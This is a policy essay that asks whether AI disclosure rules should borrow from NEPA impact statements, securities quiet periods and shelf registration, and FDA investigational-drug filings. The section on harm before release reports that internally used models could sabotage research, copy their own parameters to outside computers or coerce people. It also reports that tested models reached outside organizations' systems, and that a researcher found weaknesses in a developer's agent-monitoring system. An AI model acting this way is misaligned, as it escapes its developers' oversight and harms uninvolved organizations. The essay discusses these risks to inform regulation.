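Several scholars have proposed statements of this kind, mostly for narrower systems than frontier models. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, modeled one on NEPA in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). Police departments would have to publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting software that predicts where crime will occur or who will commit it. The statement would compare alternatives, including their likely effects on different racial groups, and the public could comment. In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed similar assessments for any public agency planning to buy an automated decision system, and also proposed letting outside researchers examine the system.

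Both proposals fit NEPA's structure, because a public body makes the decision and citizens can hold it to account. But no official makes a private developer's decision to train a model, and outsiders would have no right to sue over it unless a new law gave them one. Selbst was less hopeful about private companies in his 2021 article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. He expected their desire to avoid liability and make a profit to weaken their efforts to find and fix harms early. He still supported requiring impact assessments, because regulators would learn from the documents how companies test their systems, even if compliance was poor.

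Critics see NEPA as a warning. *Litigating the Future* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster technological development, describes NEPA as having changed from a simple disclosure rule into a "monstrous veto point". Schiff and Yates, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, blame lower courts for turning a procedural duty into a way to defeat large projects. When the council finalized the repeal of its regulations, its chairman, Katherine Scarlett, announced the end of a "regulatory reign of terror", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure* (2026).

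The council calculated in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, and that final statements averaged more than 600 pages. Agencies wrote so much because a judge might send back a study for omitting something but would rarely object to its length. Even a review that met the two-year limit set in 2023 could take longer than the useful life of an AI model. The Makah hunt shows that delays can also harm people with a strong claim to go ahead.

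NEPA is not the only cause of the delays blamed on it. In an opinion article on Bloomberg Law, lawyers who had worked for mining interests say that a gold mine in Alaska started production 17 years late because of NEPA delays and litigation. However, the lawsuit over that mine that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about the Clean Water Act. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies use the NEPA process to coordinate reviews under many other laws, and that they would still have to do those reviews without NEPA. Shorter studies may not save time, since Kranz and Perls expect agencies that cut their analysis and public comment too far to face more lawsuits.

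Much of this delay need not carry over to AI. An agency often starts an EIS by commissioning surveys of wildlife, soil and traffic, whereas a frontier developer tests its models during development anyway and has most of the evidence before launch. A new law could also limit lawsuits to missing assessments or false statements, so developers would not have to add pages to guard against every possible criticism.

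The paperwork would be harder to avoid. If a law required a long document that nobody had the power to act on, developers could have their own models write it, and few people would read it. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to help private parties more than the agencies that must answer them. An AI regulator with a small staff could have the same difficulty, because a developer could generate hundreds of pages overnight. A page limit would help, provided the developer also had to supply its test data.

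## Should promotion be banned until the required disclosure is out?

Securities law and drug law both limit what a company may say about a product before its required disclosure is finished. Frontier developers face no such limit and can advertise a model's test scores months before they publish anything about its risks. A ban on early promotion would have to be narrow to survive in American courts and to leave room for warnings about dangerous new capabilities.

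### The quiet period

A company generally may not offer shares to the public before filing a registration statement. Between filing and the date the statement takes effect, the company may make spoken offers, but the law firm Bracewell explains that any written offer must meet the legal standard for a prospectus. People call this time the "quiet period", although the SEC's glossary entry *Quiet Period* notes that the securities laws do not define the term. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping".

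The SEC reads the word "offer" broadly. Since 1957 it has warned that publicity before a sale can count as part of the selling effort if it contributes to "conditioning the public mind", even if nobody mentions the shares, so a flattering magazine profile can cause legal trouble.

Companies still have to run their businesses, so the SEC has created several safe harbors, which are types of communication that do not break the rules:

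- A company may publish a short notice with basic facts about the offering. When Anthropic announced its filing in October 2026, it gave the type of stock, the exchange and the banks' contact details, and said that the notice was not an offer, according to Free Press Journal.
- It may keep releasing the kind of factual information that it regularly gives to customers and suppliers, which is how a company can launch products during its own offering.
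- It may ask large professional investors whether they would be interested, either before or after it files.

The limits apply to the company and the people acting for it, so journalists can publish what they find. Reuters reported many details of Anthropic's draft weeks before the company released it. Anthropic told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four bankers on the deal, probably because it feared leaks, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

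### Salesforce, Google and Groupon

On May 9, 2004, the New York Times published a long article about Salesforce, a software company that was about to begin its road show. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had spent most of a day with the reporter. According to *Renewed Gun-Jumping with the Return* (2004), a note for corporate lawyers, he said the SEC prohibited him from hyping the offering, then talked about the industry and his competitors.

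Salesforce stopped the offering four days later, after discussions with SEC staff, and waited for the effect of the article to wear off. In *Amendment #7 to Form S-1*, it warned investors that the article had presented statements "in isolation", without many of the risks. It also warned that it might have to buy back the shares at the original price if a court found a violation.

Brian Lane, a former head of the SEC division that reviews offerings, told Business Recorder that a cooling-off period is "how they counter hype." It is hard to tell whether Salesforce's delay worked. The company assumed a price of $9.50 a share in its June filing but sold at $11 about six weeks after the article, and the shares closed 56 percent higher on their first day, according to eWeek's *Salesforce Stocks Surge in IPO*. Investors might have been just as eager without the article. Some investors later sued,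 complaining that Salesforce had delayed the sale but never retracted what the article said, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

Google dealt with the same problem by correcting the record. CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns* reports that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave Playboy an interview on April 22, 2004, a week before the company filed to go public. The magazine published it in August, as Google was preparing to sell its shares, and the SEC began asking questions. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus as an appendix. In *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1*, it denied breaking the law but corrected three statements in the article. Competitors had largely closed the gap in email storage that the article described, and Google had 2,292 employees, not about 1,000. The article also said that more than 65 million people used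 the search engine each day, but Google believed this was a monthly figure for the United States.

Google's method of including the interview in its prospectus was better for investors than waiting, because they could see which claims were wrong. It also made the company legally responsible for the interview.

On August 25, 2011, almost three months after the discount-coupon company Groupon filed to go public, its chief executive, Andrew Mason, emailed thousands of employees to answer bad press. He expected August revenue in the United States to rise about 12 percent from July while marketing costs fell 20 percent, according to International Business Times' *Groupon's CEO lashes out at critics ahead of IPO*. He also reminded employees that "you can't actually say any of this yet." Someone leaked the email, which Groupon had not meant investors to see.

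In its first reply to the SEC, Groupon (2011) said that Mason only wanted to raise morale and that no shares would be set aside for employees. Two weeks later, Groupon (2011) argued that the memo was ordinary business information for staff, and that it could not have stirred up interest because news results about the offering fell from about 1,690 in the week before the leak to 1,320 in the week after. That evidence is weak, because article counts do not show what investors believed. In the same letter, Groupon agreed to restate its revenue, counting only what it kept after paying merchants. Readers of the memo in August did not know that the company's reported revenue was about to shrink.

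Groupon first proposed adding excerpts from a memo to its prospectus. By October it had included the entire memo (Primack, 2011, *Groupon will keep IPO proceeds to itself*).

### Experimental drugs

Drug law restricts a company for longer. *Promotion of investigational drugs* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars a company and its researchers from claiming "in a promotional context" that a drug in trials is safe or effective for the use they are studying. The ban lasts until the FDA approves the drug, which may take years. But the rule protects the exchange of scientific information, including through the news media. A company can present trial results, good or bad, at a conference and discuss them with reporters, but it cannot run an advertisement saying that the drug works.

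Gertner (2021), in *Regulation of Drug Marketing*, lists two other safe harbors. A company may talk to insurers, who need to plan their budgets before an expensive drug arrives. Congress wrote a version of this exception into the statute in 2022, on condition that the company says the drug is unapproved and does not present it as safe or effective. A company may also run campaigns about a disease that don't promote its drug. These can prepare the market quite effectively, because patients who learn about the disease may ask for the drug as soon as it goes on sale.

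The FDA also checks advertising in advance for drugs on accelerated approval, which lets it approve a treatment for a serious condition on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone has confirmed that patients live longer or feel better. While the FDA is still reviewing the drug, the company must submit the advertisements it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval. It normally submits later material at least 30 days before using it. The reasons, according to Blankstein (2022), are that the balance of benefit and risk is especially delicate and that doctors and patients with little data are easier to mislead. Most other drug advertisements reach the FDA only when the company starts using them.

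### Why regulators ban early claims, and why they have relaxed

The main reason for both bans is that a correction may not undo a first impression. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people go on relying on a false claim after reading and understanding a correction. An investor who has spent a month looking forward to a stock may skim the risk section, and a patient who has heard that a new drug is a breakthrough may not care much about the label. The bans also give companies a reason to finish the disclosure, since they cannot promote heavily until it is out.

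Congress and the SEC have nevertheless loosened the bans, mostly for audiences able to protect themselves. In 2005 the SEC let companies keep releasing ordinary business information. In 2012 Congress let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue gauge professional investors' interest before filing, and the SEC extended this to all companies in 2019. Congress also let companies advertise some private sales if they check that every buyer is wealthy or professional. JD Supra's *The Rumors of the Death of Gun Jumping* warns that the limits still apply to most offerings.

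Companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands can generally make offers before filing, partly because investors already know a lot about them, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Registered Offering Reform and Filer Status Simplification*. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, describes the SEC's May 2026 proposal to extend such benefits to more companies.

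### What a narrow rule for AI would forbid

An AI developer can promote a model long before the transparency report is due. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which earlier models had scored under 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 with a system card the following April. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, then tested the released model, which scored about 10 percent.

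OpenAI had said that the December score used a great deal of computing power, and the released model was a different version. But no law required it to explain the difference to people who remembered the earlier score. SB 53 would not have changed this, because announcing a model does not count as deploying it.

A narrow rule could bar developers from using performance scores, demonstrations or safety claims to attract customers to a frontier model before publishing its system card. The existing bans suggest which exceptions the rule would need.

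| | Securities offering | Experimental drug | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Basic facts about the offering | News that a trial has begun, without claims that the drug works | Model name, expected date and price |
| Ordinary business | Facts that the company regularly gives customers | Campaigns about a disease | Promotion of models already on sale |
| Expert audience | Large investors | Insurers | Business customers, if told that testing is unfinished |
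| Research and warnings | No general exception | Scientific exchange | Research papers, safety warnings and reports to officials |
| End of the ban | Filing for spoken offers, effectiveness for most written ones | Approval | Publication of the system card |

Under this rule the developer could end the ban at any time by publishing the card, so the burden would be light. But without a reading period, the rule would only require the card to come out before any promotion. That would still have some value, because a reporter writing about the launch could check the company's claims against the card the same afternoon.

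Google's remedy may be a better place to start. A law could let developers promote their models early but require the eventual system card to list any major claims they made, explain how they tested them, and correct any that no longer held. OpenAI would have had to publish o3's December score next to the score of the version it sold. Some people would still see only the original claim.

### Would a ban survive in court?

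American courts protect advertising, though less strongly than political speech. The main test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements by electric utilities promoting the use of electricity. The government may ban advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. Otherwise it must show that it has a substantial interest, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that it restricts no more speech than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but its ban restricted more speech than necessary because it also covered advertisements for devices that would have saved energy.

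In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court made such laws harder to defend. Vermont had barred drug companies from marketing with records of what individual doctors prescribed, unless the doctors consented, but researchers could still use the records. The Court objected that the state had singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. An AI rule that restricted only marketing by frontier developers would be open to the same objection. The exceptions for research and warnings would make the rule narrower, which would help it under *Central Hudson*, but also more like Vermont's law.

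A year later, a federal appeals court applied these cases to drug promotion in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Alfred Caronia, a salesman, had promoted a narcolepsy drug for uses the FDA had not approved to a doctor who was secretly working with the government. The court threw out his conviction by two votes to one. It held that because doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other uses, the government could not prosecute someone simply for truthfully promoting those uses. It suggested that the government could use disclaimers instead.

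A ban on promoting AI models before disclosure would be harder to defend than the limits on promotion in drug and securities law. Selling an unapproved drug is illegal, and the Supreme Court has long allowed the government to regulate information about securities. An AI developer could argue that neither point supports a ban on promoting models, because releasing a model with a system card is legal and the developer is only advertising a future release. A judge would also want evidence that early claims do lasting harm, and the record of the quiet period in securities offerings provides little. Salesforce's share price, for example, jumped when its delayed offering went ahead.

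A duty to repeat and correct early claims would be legally safer than a ban, because courts usually accept requirements to add plain facts to advertising more readily. It could still fail in court if the government demanded opinions or disputed predictions instead of test results.

### Early warnings

A ban could also keep useful information from the public. A developer that found a new model was good at hacking two months before release might say nothing until the system card was complete, because it feared gun-jumping penalties. Business Recorder reported that many companies refused all interviews before an offering for fear of breaking the rules, even though the rules allow some interviews.

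A warning about an AI model can also be a good advertisement. A company that says its model is too good at hacking for general release gives security firms a reason to want it. Drug trial results pose the same problem, and the drug rule takes into account whether the context is promotional. For AI, lawmakers could ask whether the announcement includes a price, a waiting list or a sales contact, and whether the developer describes its test well enough for others to check. A company could still leave out the sales details, describe its test fully and issue the warning mainly to impress customers, but punishing it would probably discourage honest warnings too.

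Lawmakers would also need to state that the ban does not stop developers from answering questions about safety, or employees from raising concerns. Otherwise a company that wanted to withhold safety information could tell reporters that the law required it to stay quiet until launch day.

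## Should disclosure start before a developer uses a model internally?

A developer can use a new model internally for weeks or months before it has to issue a transparency report. During that time the model may write the company's software, run experiments and help train its successor. Drug companies once had similar freedom to test new medicines on people before selling them. Now a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA before the first person takes the drug.

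### What an IND contains

The rule applies to any experiment that gives an unapproved drug to even one person, although tests on animals or in a laboratory dish need no filing. According to eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026), the online edition of the FDA's rules, the main parts are:

- **Animal and laboratory tests.** The company supplies full data from the main toxicity studies. It also names the people who concluded that a human trial would be reasonably safe and gives their qualifications.
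- **Manufacturing.** The company describes the ingredients, how it makes the drug and checks its purity, and why the drug will remain stable during the trial.
- **The protocol.** This plan for the trial sets out who can take part, the doses, and how doctors will watch for harm.
- **The investigator's brochure.** Doctors running the trial receive this summary of the drug's known effects and likely risks.
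- **Past use in people.** The company must list any country that withdrew the drug for safety reasons.

The FDA asks for less detail at the start, when few people are at risk. A Phase I trial usually has 20 to 80 participants. Its protocol can be an outline as long as it is specific about doses and safety checks, and the company can settle the final manufacturing standards later. The FDA expects more detail as the company moves to trials with hundreds or thousands of patients.

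### The 30-day wait and the clinical hold

A clinical trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the investigational new drug application (IND), unless the agency objects. Congress ended automatic clearance after a waiting period for selling new drugs in 1962, but it still applies to testing them.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. It can impose one if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are not qualified, if the brochure is misleading, or if the filing lacks enough information to judge the risk. An official can impose a hold by telephone and must explain it in writing within 30 days. The agency normally tries to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger.

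After the FDA puts a trial on hold, the company can no longer treat a lack of response as permission to proceed. The agency has 30 days to answer a company that says it has fixed the problem, but the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees, even if the agency misses that deadline.

The company also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people in a study. The board can reject the trial or demand changes. Participants must normally give informed consent, agreeing to take part after learning about the risks. Some emergency research involves patients who cannot consent, such as those who are unconscious. For those studies, the company must wait for the FDA's written permission, even if the 30 days have passed.

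Once the trial has started, the company must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 calendar days from deciding that the event qualifies. If an unexpected reaction kills someone or threatens their life, the company has seven days from first hearing about it, so it cannot gain time by debating how to classify the event. The 15-day rule also covers new animal results that suggest a significant risk to people. Those reports go to every doctor testing the drug as well as to the FDA.

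The public learns much less. The FDA will not confirm that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public. A participant can ask for a copy of a safety report about their own case. For vaccines and other biological products, a federal regulation, *21 CFR § 601.51* (2012), kept the data in the product's file closed until the FDA licensed the product, although the commissioner could release a summary. The regulator therefore learns first, then doctors and participants, then everyone else.

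### The proposal for lighter early trials

In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress to pass a law creating a faster route into Phase I trials (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA budget proposal*). The route would let companies notify the agency of certain trials instead of filing a full investigational new drug application (IND). The National Law Review describes it as optional and limited to trials for which existing evidence is good enough, including evidence from validated alternatives to animal testing.

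The agency's main reason is competition from China and Australia. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that companies took about 380 days on average from requesting a preliminary meeting to receiving the go-ahead for an IND, compared with 220 in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from HHS, the FDA's parent department, gives the same figure but ends the count when the company files the IND. It adds that the 30-day wait is comparable to those in China and Australia, and that ethics approval and hospital contracts can take up to 13 months more.

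The 30 days are therefore a small part of the delay, most of which companies spend preparing evidence. They often prepare more than the FDA wants because they are unsure what it requires. The department thinks clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. An AI law that required a filing before internal use would cause similar delays if developers had to guess how much testing was enough.

A notification system can keep expert review without having the national regulator do most of it. In Australia, hospital and university ethics committees review the science and the ethics, while the regulator does mostly administrative work, according to *HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA* by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that wants the United States to copy the Australian system. The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*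 reports that members of the House committee that sets the FDA's budget have encouraged a pilot on this model for lower-risk drugs.

The department's own pilot, announced in June, is more cautious. Outside research institutions would help companies prepare their INDs, but the FDA would still make the decision, reviewing parts of each IND as they arrived. Akin Gump's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* treats this pilot as separate from the proposal to Congress.

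Neither version would let a drug company judge alone whether its trial is safe. Frontier developers don't need approval from any equivalent of an ethics board before their staff use a new model. If lawmakers copied the notification for AI without the independent committee, they would leave out the body that does most of the reviewing in Australia.

### Harm before release

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, argued for earlier rules in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A capable model used internally could sabotage the developer's research, copy its own parameters to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone has decided whether to release the model, so tests just before release would come too late to catch it. METR pointed out that laboratories working with dangerous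 germs must take precautions from the beginning, and objected that secret development exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on what companies should reveal. It also describes dangers that don't require a model to have goals of its own. Thieves could steal a model that the public doesn't know exists, an employee could misuse a model that has no outside oversight, and a faulty model that writes training data could pass its faults on to the next model.

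METR's argument was mostly a prediction in 2025. In 2026, models that developers were testing reached other organizations' computer systems, including those of government agencies. Those organizations had not agreed to take part in any test, and a report published at release could not have warned them because they were exposed during testing, before release.

The incidents are weaker evidence that a filing would have helped. A developer that wrongly believed it had sealed off its test environment would have reported in the filing that the environment was sealed. But a reviewer might have asked how the developer had checked, much as the FDA asks for toxicity data and not just the company's opinion that a drug is safe. The incidents also involved testing, in which developers often ask a model to attack something, so they are less informative about the risks of using a model for everyday programming.

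Drug trials face stricter rules when participants have not consented. Emergency research without consent requires the FDA's written permission, and it is the closest precedent for AI tests that could harm outsiders. Lawmakers could require similar permission for only the riskiest experiments, such as those that give a model hacking tools and a possible route to the internet, and let other internal work go ahead after a simple notice.

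### What the laws require now

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. New York's law requires similar confidential summaries. As in drug law, officials receive the information before the public does. But the summary can arrive after internal use has begun, and the California office cannot order a developer to stop.

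Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what developers must disclose about internal use. The law does require large developers to publish frameworks describing how they review risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The frameworks must also explain how they would deal with a model that evades oversight. If a developer promised to test every model before wide internal use, that promise would be binding, but the law does not require developers to make one. The same is true of testing before release.

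In Europe, the Code of Practice requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or testing other models. The AI Office could learn from the report that a company had used a model for four months to train its successor, but only afterwards, because the report is due when the model goes on the market. A company that never put the model on the market might only have to give the Commission the early notice.

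In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a federal framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with AI developers. The framework would fill a gap in the transparency reports, which describe a finished model and need not cover how much of the development work another model did.

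### What a useful filing would say

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four groups: what the internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards apply, and who is in charge. They recommend starting with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviors does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the models it sells?
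3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most revealing, because a company can have an excellent written policy and still accept most of a model's changes without reading them. The answer is also a figure that officials can compare across reports.

These questions correspond to parts of an IND. Test results take the place of the animal studies, and the planned uses and safeguards take the place of the protocol. Before giving the model access to their files, employees could receive a list of its known faults, similar to the investigator's brochure. None of the four questions corresponds to the manufacturing section, but a description of how the company protects the model's parameters from theft would serve a similar purpose.

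Choosing which models to cover is harder than choosing the questions. Much of the earlier work defined an internal model as one that only the company's staff can use. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does sensitive work such as research, testing or generating training data, even if it is also sold to customers. Their definition fits the risk better, because a model on public sale can still damage its successor if the company lets it change the training code.

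Drug law has a narrower rule that would reduce the paperwork. Researchers studying a drug already on sale usually need no IND if the study doesn't significantly increase the risk and isn't meant to support a new use or advertising claim. An AI law could exempt everyday office use of a released model but require notice when the company removes the model's safeguards or puts it in charge of training another model.

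### Is there a moment of first use?

An IND depends on a clear event, the first dose. A model may have no such event, because training does not end on a particular day and researchers try out unfinished versions. Anthropic, for example, has said it widely used its Mythos model internally during the later stages of development. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there are probably no natural moments at which to report.

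That conclusion seems too strong. They also mention that Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test whether Mythos Preview would misbehave before making it widely available to staff. If a company can schedule a test before wide internal use, it can send a notice at the same time. SB 53 also assumes that companies make a recognizable decision to use a model "extensively" internally.

A law could avoid the problem by naming several events that a company's own computer records would show:

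- Staff outside the team that built the model gain access to it.
- The model starts running code or using the internet without a person approving each step.
- The model begins changing the training code or data of another frontier model.

Companies could still argue about borderline cases, such as a team of 300 people that built the model together. But these disputes would be about access records, which are easier to check than a company's opinion about when a model became dangerous.

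### Would every change need a new filing?

Developers also object that they update internal models constantly, and that a wait before each update would halt research. The IND rules deal with this by having the company keep its filing up to date. If the company raises a dose, it must send the change to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval, but it does not have to wait another 30 days. If a change removes an immediate danger, the company can make it at once and tell the FDA afterward. It can wait until its annual report to tell the FDA about small changes to a Phase I trial that do not affect safety.

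Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report after any significant change in how they use internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) that a company should update its report when something undermines its published argument that the model is safe. A large jump in ability would call for a full report, but after a quarter with little change, the company would need to do little more than confirm that its last report still held. It would have to report any new kind of sensitive use, even if it thought the risk was unchanged.

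The weakness is that the company decides what counts as significant, and it has a reason to set a high threshold, especially when a report would delay a project or make the company look bad. If significant changes came every week, its staff might also fill in reports carelessly. Fixed dates are easier to enforce because an official can see that a report is missing without knowing anything about the model.

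### Secrecy and security

A public filing could tell competitors that a company had a powerful new model months before launch. Charnock and colleagues worry that if companies learned a rival was moving more computing power into its own research, they would feel pushed to do the same. Detailed accounts of safeguards could also help hackers or a misbehaving model get around them.

Most of these problems concern publication, and the IND shows that a filing can be useful while remaining secret. A company could give officials the full details, publish a short summary, and wait to publish sensitive facts, such as which earlier model its new one came from. A government office holding such filings from every developer would still be an attractive target for spies. Officials could lower that risk by keeping the details of safeguards out of the filings and inspecting them at the company.

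Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. Doctors and patients in a drug trial see the effects directly and can report them, but outsiders normally cannot use an internal model. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead officials, because developers' published frameworks create a written record. That is optimistic, because the record helps only if someone can later compare it with what happened inside the company.

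Outside inspections would give officials something to compare with a developer's own disclosures. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. These arrangements were voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have refused.

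A duty to report its findings could also make a company less eager to look for problems. Drug law counters this by allowing the FDA to put a trial on hold when the filing contains too little information. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives officials a similar power over internal use.

### A filing for each model or a regular summary

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced plans to assess the risk from each company as a whole, on a regular schedule, instead of examining one model at a time. That suits internal use, where a dozen models may work together and the danger may come from their combination. A company-wide summary also covers older models that are now used for new tasks, but it can miss a new model or use that begins between assessments.

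| | Filing before each model's internal use | Summary every three months |
|---|---|---|
| When officials learn of a new model | Before wide use begins | Up to about three months later |
| What it shows best | One model's abilities, access and safeguards | How the company uses all its models together |
| What it can miss | Later changes, unless the company sends updates | A problem that starts and ends between reports |
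| Work for the developer | Rises with the number of models | Steady and predictable |
| Chance to prevent harm | Good, if someone has the power to impose a hold | Limited to use that is still continuing |

Suppose a developer sends its summary on January 2 and gives a new model to all its engineers on January 5. California might not hear about the model until early April, and the company could have released it to the public by then. In that case, the state would learn about the internal risks after customers had the system card.

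A short notice for each model, perhaps a few pages long, would close that gap without replacing the summaries. It could cover the model's test results, the systems it can reach and the person responsible for switching it off. The quarterly summary would then report what happened. Drug companies already work this way, filing before the first dose and reporting each year. The notice would be much less useful unless officials could ask questions and, in serious cases, delay the model's use until the company answers.

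## Can regular company reports replace a full report for every release?

A large public company can decide one afternoon to sell new shares and finish the sale before the market opens the next morning. It does not have to write a new disclosure document from scratch, because it already publishes regular reports and can refer buyers to them. Frontier developers release models and updates so often that lawmakers might want a similar arrangement, with one thorough report a year and a short supplement at each release. This would work well for small updates to a model the developer has already assessed, but a new model would still need most of a full report.

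### Annual, quarterly and event reports

Once a company has sold shares to the public, it has to keep reporting. Its annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts and describes the business and its risks. The company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters, and the annual report covers the fourth. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*, larger companies have 40 days from the end of the quarter to file Form 10-Q, and the rest have 45.

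Companies must report some events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, rather than wait for the next regular report. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide for investors, lists these events. A company must file if it goes bankrupt, dismisses its auditor, or concludes that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts. It is fairly clear when these events have happened, but some others require a filing only if they are material to investors. For example, a retailer with many stores would not normally report the lease on one more.

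Companies must also report any waiver of their ethics code for a top executive. An AI law could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. If a framework allowed exceptions, the developer would have to announce each one within a few days. For example, it would have to announce that it had released a model before finishing a planned test.

### How shelf registration works

Shelf registration lets a company register securities now and sell them later. The company files a short registration statement, Form S-3, with a base prospectus that describes in general terms what it may sell. The prospectus refers to the company's annual report and other filings instead of repeating its accounts and risks. Juarez and colleagues explain that later reports become part of the prospectus automatically.

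Suppose a retailer files a shelf registration in March 2026 and sells bonds in September 2027. It adds a supplement of perhaps a few dozen pages with the price, the terms and any new risks. The buyer also has the annual report from early 2027, two quarterly reports and any event reports since. The company is responsible for errors in those reports as if it had reprinted them in the prospectus.

A registration statement of this kind lasts three years. Its replacement must contain everything the rules require at that time, although it too can refer to other filings (Code of Federal Regulations, *Delayed or continuous offering and sale of securities*, 2024). If the SEC has not yet cleared the replacement, the company can keep using the old statement for up to 180 more days.

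A company's access to shelf registration depends on its reporting record and its public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. The largest companies do not wait for the SEC, because their shelf registrations take effect on filing. In May 2026 the SEC proposed opening shelf registration to many more companies.

| Company | Present rule | SEC proposal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
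| Public for less than 12 months | Cannot use Form S-3 | Could use it at once, but the SEC would still have to declare the filing effective |
| Public float under $75 million | Can generally sell shares worth up to a third of its float in any 12 months, if listed on an exchange | No limit on the amount |
| Public float of at least $75 million, with 12 months of timely reports | No limit on the amount | No limit on the amount |
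| Public float of at least $700 million, or at least $1 billion of registered debt sold in three years | Filing takes effect immediately | Immediate effect for any eligible company with listed shares and 12 months of reporting, whatever its size |

Anthropic's first offering, for example, took effect on November 18, 2026, so under the present rule's one-year wait it could not use Form S-3 until about December 2027, even though its shares are worth far more than $700 million. Under the proposal it could use the form much sooner, though companies and their insiders usually promise the banks not to sell more shares for 180 days after a first offering.

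When the SEC last overhauled this system, it said it wanted investors to have more timely information "without mandating delays in the offering process" (SEC, 2005). Frontier developers ask for something similar.

### Who checks the company when sales are fast

The drawback is that banks have less time to check what the company says. The underwriters in a public offering can be liable for a misleading prospectus unless they investigated it properly. In a first offering they have months to question managers and read contracts, but in a shelf sale they may have a day or less. The SEC acknowledged in 2007 that the "short time horizon of shelf offerings" may leave underwriters less time for independent scrutiny. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a coalition of consumer, labor and investor groups, quotes that passage to argue against the new proposal. It points out that a private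 investor putting money into the same company would normally insist on meeting its managers and seeing its internal documents.

Underwriters can partly make up for the lost time by following a company between sales, so that they need to ask only what has changed since their last call. This works less well for a company with a short history, whose accounting and reporting systems have had little testing. A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes registered offering reform* (2026) warns that banks may need to check newly public companies more thoroughly if the SEC adopts the proposal.

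Outside evaluators of AI models would face the same problem. If a developer contacts them only when a release is ready, they get a short supplement with almost nothing to check and no time to check it. They would need access throughout the year to become familiar with the developer's earlier models and test methods before the next model arrived.

### The SEC's proposals

The SEC's commissioners unanimously supported the shelf proposal. According to White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026), it rests on the theory that timely and current reports matter more than a company's size or the length of its record. The size test dates from when filings existed only on paper and investors had to visit an SEC reading room or pay for copies. Regulators assumed that information about large, established companies had spread through the market. Investors can now read any filing online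 for free. The SEC estimates that about 1,127 more companies could use shelf registration without a cap, and that each filing would save them about $388,000 a year.

Critics reply that a report that is easy to find may still go unread. According to Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, the SEC considered dropping the size test in 2007 and decided against it, concluding that technology can help a market follow a company but cannot create interest in it. The coalition also cites an SEC study from the same period, in which three-quarters of comparable smaller companies sold no more than a third of their float in a year. It argues that removing the cap would therefore mostly help the few companies whose large sales do the most damage to existing shareholders.

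Even lawyers who favor the proposal see some value in a wait. Juarez and colleagues think a new public company needs time to develop orderly reporting. According to Free Writings & Perspectives' *ABA weighs in on SEC's registered offering and filer status proposals* (2026), an American Bar Association committee supported wider access but said a brief waiting period might help.

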